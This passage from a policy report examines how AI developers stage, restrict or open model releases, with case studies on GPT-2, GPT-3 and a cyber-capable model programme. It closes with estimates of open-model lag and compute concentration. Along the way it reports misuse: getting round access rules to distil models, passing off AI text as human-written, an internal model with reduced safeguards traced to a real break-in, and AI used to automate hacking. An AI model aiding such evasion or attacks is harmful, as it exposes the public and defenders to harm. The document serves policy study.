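During the delay, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. The group at Cornell University found that making the model bigger brought smaller and smaller gains in its ability to fool readers. OpenAI also watched online forums where people had planned disinformation before, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical skill, but almost no concrete plans. Solaiman and colleagues count this among the reasons for publishing the full model, but admit that they could not see what governments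 or skilled criminals were doing.

OpenAI could learn only a limited amount from observing the small version. Holding back the large version made sense only if it could do harmful things that the small one couldn't, and nobody could observe those in the small one.

Restricting access also provoked some of the copying. The Grover team and the Brown students both wanted to study GPT-2, and they built their own versions because OpenAI gave them too little access or none. This suggests that a developer who wants a delay to last should give researchers ample access, which OpenAI could not easily do in 2019 without handing over the weights.

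### Use without possession

GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, was too expensive for a student to copy. Shevlane cites estimates that training took 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would take 72 days to train GPT-2 and almost 25 years to train GPT-3. Nobody had published an equivalent of GPT-3 by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it.

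In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 as a service that ran on its own computers. The idea had started as a tool for its staff, and the company also wanted the revenue. The safeguards that grew up around this service are still the basis of structured access, and the most elaborate current version is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which lets security professionals use Claude models with fewer restrictions. The process goes roughly like this:

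1. The developer finds out who the user is. OpenAI began with a waiting list and later admitted anyone in an approved country. Anthropic asks individuals for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their registration number.
2. The user explains what the model is for. OpenAI reviewed every application built on GPT-3 before its launch. It refused those that posted on social media, carried out credit checks or simply passed the whole model on to others. Anthropic approves work on an applicant's own systems first and requires a separate application for work on behalf of customers.
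3. The developer limits use. GPT-3 customers had quotas, and by default they saw only the model's five likeliest choices for the next fragment of text. Both limits made distillation harder.
4. The developer monitors what goes in and out. By March 2021 GPT-3 was writing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI built programs to flag suspicious text. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it keep their data for this purpose.
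5. If something goes wrong, the developer changes the rules or shuts the user out.

In April 2021 OpenAI's monitoring found that players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter. Players complained that the filter also blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", but OpenAI could not have intervened if it had published GPT-3's weights.

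OpenAI missed a simpler trick in summer 2020, when Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, had a doctoral student with access to GPT-3 run his prompts. For two weeks Porr posted about one GPT-3 article a day as if a person had written them, and one reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. The articles were ordinary self-help, so the text gave OpenAI no reason for suspicion. Only someone who knew where Porr was posting them could have spotted the deception.

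Unlike the staged release of GPT-2, structured access lets the developer allow one use of a model while forbidding another, and reverse a decision later. Both advantages depend on keeping the weights secure. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

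### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

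Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that could repair such flaws. Anthropic named eleven partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

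Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic had also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and here it published enough detail to judge how reliable the findings are. The model rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Human experts, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were both real and serious. If the unchecked ones are similar, about 3,900 of the total are real and serious.

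Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. The maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners were chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those given access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

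Then, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The public model, Fable 5, and the restricted one, Mythos 5, are the same model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about hacking or about dangerous biology or chemistry, the system can block the request and pass it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic as saying that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions and that testers found no universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards in general.

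The timing is awkward for Anthropic, which wrote as late as 2 June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. The company may have finished such safeguards that week, or it may have decided that somewhat weaker ones would do. Outsiders could not tell which, because it had not said in advance what test the safeguards had to pass. Selective access is supposed to widen as evidence of safety accumulates, but this is hard to verify when the developer sets the standard, runs the tests and announces the result.

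### Tiers for open weights

Other researchers want to apply the same gradual approach to publishing weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers of openness based on each model's risks. A developer could publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that those risks can be controlled. Independent experts and public safety institutes would set the thresholds and assess the models, and governments would enforce the rules and prepare society for misuse.

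Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that standard tests often miss this damage. Testers would therefore have to retrain an open model themselves and test the result.

To see how such a system might work, suppose a regulator used four tiers:

| What testers find | Who gets access |
|---|---|
| The model is a serious help to attackers, and testers can get round its safeguards | Chosen defenders, through a service |
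| It is a serious help to attackers, but the safeguards hold | The public, through a service |
| Without safeguards it helps attackers a little, and defences are nearly ready | The public through a service, and approved researchers with the weights on secure machines |
| Without safeguards it adds nothing to what people can already download | Anyone, with the weights |

Mythos Preview was in the first tier in April, and according to Anthropic, Fable 5 belonged in the second by June. A regulator who puts a model in too open a tier can correct the mistake if that tier is the first or second, and perhaps the third, but not if it is the fourth. Moving a model into the fourth tier should therefore require much better evidence than the earlier moves.

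The tiers would also have to bind every developer. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In 2025 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was voluntary, and Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-2. It chose to delay the release, but the delay lasted only until someone else published a similar model.

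### The power to choose

Project Glasswing let Anthropic decide whose defences improved first. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI was already vetting security researchers in a similar way and giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

Critics have some grounds to object to the choice of partners. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security companies that were not on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic also stood to profit, since partners who had used up their free credits were to pay two and a half times the later price of Fable 5. But Google and Microsoft develop rival models, so Anthropic was not simply shutting out its competitors.

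Supporters of the policy reply that the people who repair software need the model before the people who attack it. An attacker can use a flaw immediately, while a defender has to confirm it, write a fix and wait for users to install it. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos had found, and by convention the finder waits about another 45 days before publishing the details, so the process takes about two months even when everything goes well. If everyone got the model on the same day, attackers could exploit flaws for most of that time. Three security organisations cited by CyberScoop expect attackers with AI to overwhelm many defenders in the near term.

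This is a good argument for a head start, but it doesn't justify every advantage that the chosen companies get. When Mozilla uses Mythos to repair Firefox, everyone who uses the browser benefits. When a security company uses the model to build a better product, the company and its customers benefit, and its competitors fall behind. The defenders' need for time supports early access for repairs much more than for product development. Anthropic approves work on behalf of customers separately, so it can treat the two uses differently.

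The argument also weakens as the head start gets longer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Hundreds of confirmed flaws had yet to be reported, and the main shortage was of people to fix software. Keeping other defenders out for longer would not have provided more of these people.

### The people left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them, or roughly one in a thousand. Since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access:

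| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit |
| Red Team | authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | organisations | 25 |

An applicant's country matters most at the highest level of access. All eleven named partners in April were American, and Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized access together with the US government. A Brazilian company that tests Brazil's power grid therefore needs the US government to look favourably on its application, and may have to describe its work to US officials in detail.

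Small firms face more paperwork. A testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work to get Red Team access. These requirements are a sensible way to keep out criminals using newly created companies, but they also keep out honest beginners. Independent researchers cannot get beyond the Defense level, however skilled they are. Money is a smaller obstacle for some open-source developers because Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of free credits for them in August, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports.

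Some research is harder at any level of access. People who study how models work inside need the weights, which none of these levels provides. In biology, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to researchers it had approved. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, also mentions safeguards that switch to an Opus model for frontier language-model development. Some of the people affected may be building competing models, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in which work these safeguards cover.

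Fairer selection would start with somebody else making the decisions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. It would particularly help auditors, who may hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer can cut them off. Anthropic itself wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing. It does publish its criteria now, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but the company still makes the decision. A fair system would also need:

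- priority for applicants whose software many people depend on, whatever they can pay;
- written reasons for a refusal, and an appeal to someone outside the company;
- a lottery when there are more qualified applicants than places;
- a date on which the head start ends, unless the developer can show that ending it would be dangerous.

A board would have to work fast, because any time it spends deliberating comes out of the defenders' head start. It would also need members from several countries, because an American board could be independent of Anthropic and still put American applicants first.

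## Does withholding a model delay its misuse?

Withholding a model delays misuse only while attackers cannot get the same ability another way. If they can download an equally good model a week later, even a board that allocates early access well achieves little. The value of the delay also depends on who is delayed and on what defenders could have done with the model in the meantime.

### How long the lead lasts

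The replication lag is the time between when a capability first appears in one developer's model and when it appears in a model that anyone can download. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag for hacking was four to seven months.

AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, looked for the closed model that each open one matched, and counted the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of test:

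- The models tried 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Eighteen tasks needed little experience of cybersecurity, and eight usually took an expert with more than ten years of it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February.
- The models also attacked simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months before it.

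AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model can also get stuck either because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task.

Epoch AI combines many tests of general ability into one index. On this index, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

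Two other estimates for hacking fall within AISI's range. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which rates models by how long human experts take to do the same tasks, puts the older GLM-5's lag at 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from October 2026 for GLM-5.3, then the best open model at hacking.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | about 3 |
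| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | 4 |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | general | 6 |
| AISI, for models from 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, for GLM-5 | hacking | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimates all put the lag at several months, but they show no clear trend and may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the gap is almost twice as long on the private tests. If Epoch AI's index understates the gap by as much, the gap in general ability is closer to eight months than four. Part of the difference between public and private results may arise because outside companies often host the open models for private tests and may run them badly.

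This method also counts only the abilities that an open model has already matched. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict when open models would match them.

Kimi K3 had not caught up with the strongest closed models by late July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The strongest closed models ran code of their choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

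Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found that at the end of 2025 no publicly tested model could solve any scenario in its hardest set of attacks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models began to solve some early in 2026, and that K3 followed within months. The closed models remained much more reliable over long operations, so an attacker who only needs to succeed once may have a shorter wait than one who needs a dependable tool.

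### How models and methods get out

Competitors often work out methods for themselves, as the students who copied GPT-2 did. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for why Z.ai is close to the frontier is that it is very good at its work. The researchers behind its models published the first GLM in March 2021, well before ChatGPT. Secrecy about methods and a shortage of chips both slow competitors down, but a developer that announces a new ability shows them that it is possible.

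Courts do little to stop employees from taking what they know to a competitor. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other secrets to their new jobs there. A federal judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one engineer, Xuechen Li, to take xAI's secrets, or that Li revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Useful knowledge may still have moved between the companies, because an engineer can remember which experiments failed without copying any files.

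Leaked weights are worse for the developer. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on the internet forum 4chan, and people could then get them without applying to Meta. A spy who steals the weights of an unreleased model gets the model without any delay, and may keep the theft secret.

A withheld model can also do harm without its weights leaving the developer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that it used only internally. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for a test of hacking ability.

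The most disputed route is distillation. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, counts six accused companies, and Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among them. The agencies wrote that the companies sent requests through several channels to get round access rules, bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge.

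In reply, China's foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, but it defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, some of them on Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The commerce ministry's reply was more about whether distillation is wrong than about how much of it Chinese companies do.

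It is also unclear how much distillation shortens the lag. In his July reply for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents K3's poor results on the Chrome flaws as support for the accusations. That is plausible, because a model trained on another's answers learns least about the subjects the other refuses to discuss. But Moonshot may simply have put little effort into training K3 to hack.

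A withheld model is safer from distillation than a closed model that the public can use. Anyone with a subscription can collect answers from a public service, but only a couple of hundred organisations chosen by Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview. A developer that wants to keep its lead as long as possible therefore has to give up most of its customers.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or keep them, and somebody else will publish an equally good model after L months. Let h be the harm that publication would add each month until then, and b the benefit it would add. Withholding the weights then has these effects:

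harm averted ≤ h × L

benefit lost = b × L

If h is $30 million a month and b is $20 million, the two ends of AISI's range give:

| | L = 4 months | L = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted, at most | $120 million | $210 million |
| Benefit lost | $80 million | $140 million |
| Net gain from withholding, at most | $40 million | $70 million |

If the two monthly figures were swapped, withholding would lose at least $40 million or $70 million. A longer lag increases the gain or loss from withholding, but in this simple case it cannot turn a loss into a gain.

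The estimate of averted harm is an upper limit because withholding the model does not delay every attacker. If $18 million of the monthly harm would come from foreign agencies that already have an equally good model, withholding averts at most $48 million in four months or $84 million in seven, which is less than the lost benefit in both cases.

A small chance of disaster can matter even more. If publication added a 0.1 percent chance each month of a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, h would rise by $1 billion a month, fifty times the benefit in the example. Nobody knows this probability to within a factor of ten, so careful people doing the same calculation can reach opposite conclusions.

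The calculation also treats the lag as fixed, but the lag depends on what other developers decide. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) object to the argument that publishing is harmless because somebody else would soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasons this way, the field publishes work that all of them would rather have withheld. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

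Open developers sometimes wait before releasing weights. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. If all open developers waited an extra three months, a lag of four to seven months would become seven to ten.

American developers cannot delay misuse alone by withholding their models, since most of the best open models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concludes that the United States should pay its own developers to build safer open models instead of letting China dominate. He suggests the government promise tens of billions of dollars for models that meet set standards of performance and safety. That might give users a safer choice, but attackers could still download the Chinese models.

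### Who is delayed

Commey has turned the question of who is delayed into a mathematical model with three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a model or buy access through intermediaries.
- Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get.
- Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect organisations, often with little money.

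If a developer withholds a model, adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one is constant over time. If λ is the group's rate of success per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of having a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λ·t)

Immediate release would raise this chance to 1. The ability that release adds for a group, compared with withholding, is therefore

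q × e^(−λ·t)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of withholding, 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute. Release would have given the model to the other 39 percent of adversaries and the other 50 percent of defenders. If both groups find the model equally useful, release adds more for the defenders.

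Release always adds more for whichever side is slower to find substitutes. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after a year. Opportunistic attackers hardly look for substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model whatever the other rates are.

Commey then compares four policies by their total welfare, which is the benefit minus the harm in each period, with later periods counting for less, minus a one-off cost for anything that nobody can undo. A computer tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. The second column gives the share of combinations in which each policy did best:

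| Policy | Best in |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6 percent |
| Give chosen defenders a head start, then publish | 31.3 percent |
| Keep the model behind a controlled service | 18.3 percent |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8 percent |

Users can remove the safeguards under safeguarded publication, but Commey assumes that many casual attackers won't bother. With wider ranges for the inputs, controlled access does best in 32.3 percent of cases, almost as often as safeguarded publication. These percentages depend on which combinations of inputs the computer tries, so they are not probabilities.

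The ranking depends more on the harm from opportunistic attackers than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries. Controlled access ranks first in only 2.5 percent of combinations when that harm is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it is in the highest quarter. By comparison, it ranks first in 25.3 percent of cases when sophisticated adversaries are slowest and 12.9 percent when they are fastest. This weakens the popular argument against withholding a model, which is that foreign spies will get it anyway.

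Commey's model probably overstates the difference between adversaries and defenders because it assumes that each group finds a substitute independently. In practice, the next good open model reaches everyone on the same day, so adversaries can be ahead of defenders only until then. At Commey's rates, withholding still favours adversaries, but not by much. After four months, 27 percent of adversaries and 21 percent of defenders would have found a substitute, and after seven months, 43 and 34 percent would have.

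The model also shows what a head start needs. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)·τ))

Commey sets μ at 2.5, so defenders need just under five months on average. If an open model ends their head start after four months, they have about a 50 percent chance of finishing in time. If it ends after seven months, the chance is 63 percent. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11 percent chance of finishing in time, and an unlimited one would barely improve their chances. Commey stresses that all these rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

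### Tests and incidents

Testers of recent open models have hardly needed to remove the safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but complied when asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the British and American tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would also help develop attacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models it was compared with.

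The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary criminal gets only the public versions, which have safeguards, so the scores overstate K3's disadvantage for that person. The open models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open GLM-5.2.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that the copy still did worse than o3, a closed model it had released that spring.

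None of these results measures actual harm. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, don't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and are deliberately built with a way in. Epoch AI's October 2026 work on Firefox comes closest to a realistic test. Mozilla publishes repairs to the browser's code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study a repair to find the flaw it fixes. GLM 5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, and the attacks would have needed only one click from a victim.

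Two of the best-documented real attacks involved closed models, so withholding the weights did not prevent them. One was OpenAI's own break-in at Hugging Face. The other was a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in that campaign.

Anthropic could investigate the spying campaign because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no developer would have had records, and the victims might never have learned that AI was involved. A list of known incidents will therefore include too few incidents involving open models, so it doesn't show that open models are safer.

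### Attackers and defenders

Microsoft and the other signers of the July letter expect open models to help defenders more than attackers, but Amodei doubts it. Shevlane and Dafoe examined this disagreement six years earlier, when researchers were arguing about GPT-2.

They observed that defenders of publication had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where experts usually publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, argued for openness from opposite premises. He first criticised OpenAI's delay because, he said, such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he wrote that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

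Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers more if they could not have found the knowledge themselves but can use it. People with moderate skill gain the most, since experts don't need the help and beginners can't apply it. Publication helps defenders more if they did not already know about the danger, many of them will work on a solution, and a solution exists that can spread quickly and cheaply.

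Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates install it on millions of computers. Other fields lack such quick fixes. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Some viruses still have no vaccine, so publishing a way to make them would help attackers and do little for anyone else.

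This suggests that the letter is mostly right about finding flaws in software, and that Amodei is mostly right about biology. His example of a pandemic virus meets almost none of the conditions, and even a finished vaccine would have to reach billions of people. Shevlane and Dafoe expected the security benefits of openness to be weaker in AI generally than in computer security. A general-purpose model has many skills, and a developer can't release its skill at repairing software without also releasing its skill at biology, unless the developer has found a way to remove the biology skill from the weights.

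Even in software, the advantage for defenders is shrinking. The argument for publishing flaws depends on repairs reaching users before most attackers can exploit the flaws, and Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that an open model can now produce an exploit before the repair arrives. Mozilla could respond by keeping its repairs private until the update is ready, which would make Firefox's development a little less open.

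Large organisations with old equipment are in a worse position. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, answers that a gang of extortionists can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Both can be right, since Delangue is talking about protection that is already installed.

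Access to the weights doesn't help every defender equally. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital owns. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run GLM 5.2 itself. It now advises defenders to have an open model ready for emergencies, but it still wants closed services to keep their safeguards.

### Measurements that would settle it

The tests Amodei wants before release can show what a model is able to do, but not how many people will use it for attacks or how quickly defenders will react. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute, how much harm comes from people who depend on a public release, and how often closed services refuse legitimate defensive work.

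Developers could already publish how many security professionals complain about a refusal, how many of those complaints are justified, and how long it takes to get an exception. Speed matters because a company under attack can't wait a week for permission.

Researchers could use attack records to estimate how much harm a release adds. They would sort known software flaws into those that a new open model can exploit in tests and those that it can't, then count real attacks on each kind before and after the release. If attacks on the first kind rose by 30 percent and on the second by 10 percent, the release would probably account for most of the difference. Studying several releases would give a more reliable estimate than studying one, because a single criminal gang can distort the figures for a few months.

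The value of a head start is easier to measure, because Anthropic has dated records of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Testers could have the best open model search the same software as it was in April 2026. Suppose it finds 400 of the same flaws. If users had installed fixes for 300 of them before the open model's weights came out, the head start protected people from three-quarters of the flaws that attackers could now find. If users had installed fixes for only 40, defenders were mostly unable to use the extra time.

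## Who holds the computing power

Anyone who wants to train or run a large model depends on whoever has the chips. Estimates of who has them differ, mostly because they count different things. One count of ownership found that five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, while a count of the places where customers can rent compute found that only a fifth are in the United States.

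### From chip designer to customer

The compute market has five layers. A company designs a chip, a foundry makes it, an owner installs it in a data centre, a developer trains and runs models on it, and customers pay to use the models.

When someone asks Claude a question, the answer may come from an Amazon campus in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips there had about as much computing power as 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Amazon designed and owns the chips, TSMC made them, and Anthropic rents them.

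One company can work in several layers. Google designs chips, rents some to Anthropic and trains its own Gemini models on others. Meta owns many chips but has no cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

### The largest owners

Companies rarely say how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from chip sales. According to its *Methodology*, it estimates total sales from the chipmakers' revenue and typical prices, then divides the chips among buyers using Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own capital spending. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, the short numbers that many AI programs use. This ignores differences in memory and software, so the totals are approximate.

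By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Google owned roughly a quarter of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for the next four owners, which I've rounded here:

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share (percent) | Share squared |
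|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25 | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5 | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 million | 71.25 | 1,239 |

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share of a market, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight. One company with 20 percent adds 400 points, while twenty companies with 1 percent each add 20 in total.

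The five largest owners contribute about 1,240 points. The other 29 percent adds almost nothing if spread over very many owners, and at most about 140 points if none of them is larger than Oracle. The index is therefore between 1,240 and 1,380, about the same as in a market of seven or eight equal companies. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

Meta does not rent out its chips, and Google says only about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Leaving out Meta's chips, half of Google's and all Chinese-owned chips reduces the total to about 14 million. The five-company calculation still gives about 1,270 points, because Google's share falls while Microsoft's rises.

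Other layers are much more concentrated. The table takes the older foundry figures from Sastry and colleagues, and the shares for chip design and cloud services from *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress.

| Layer | Market shares | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced contract chipmaking, 2020 | TSMC about 90 percent, Samsung the rest | about 8,200 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia 70 to 95 percent | at least 4,900 |
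| Cloud services of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft and Google two-thirds together | at least 1,480 |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | the five companies above | 1,240 to 1,380 |

A developer that has a dispute with one cloud company can try another, but competing cloud companies depend largely on the same chip designer and the same foundry.

### The developers who use the chips

A list of users looks quite different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

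| Developer | Middle estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

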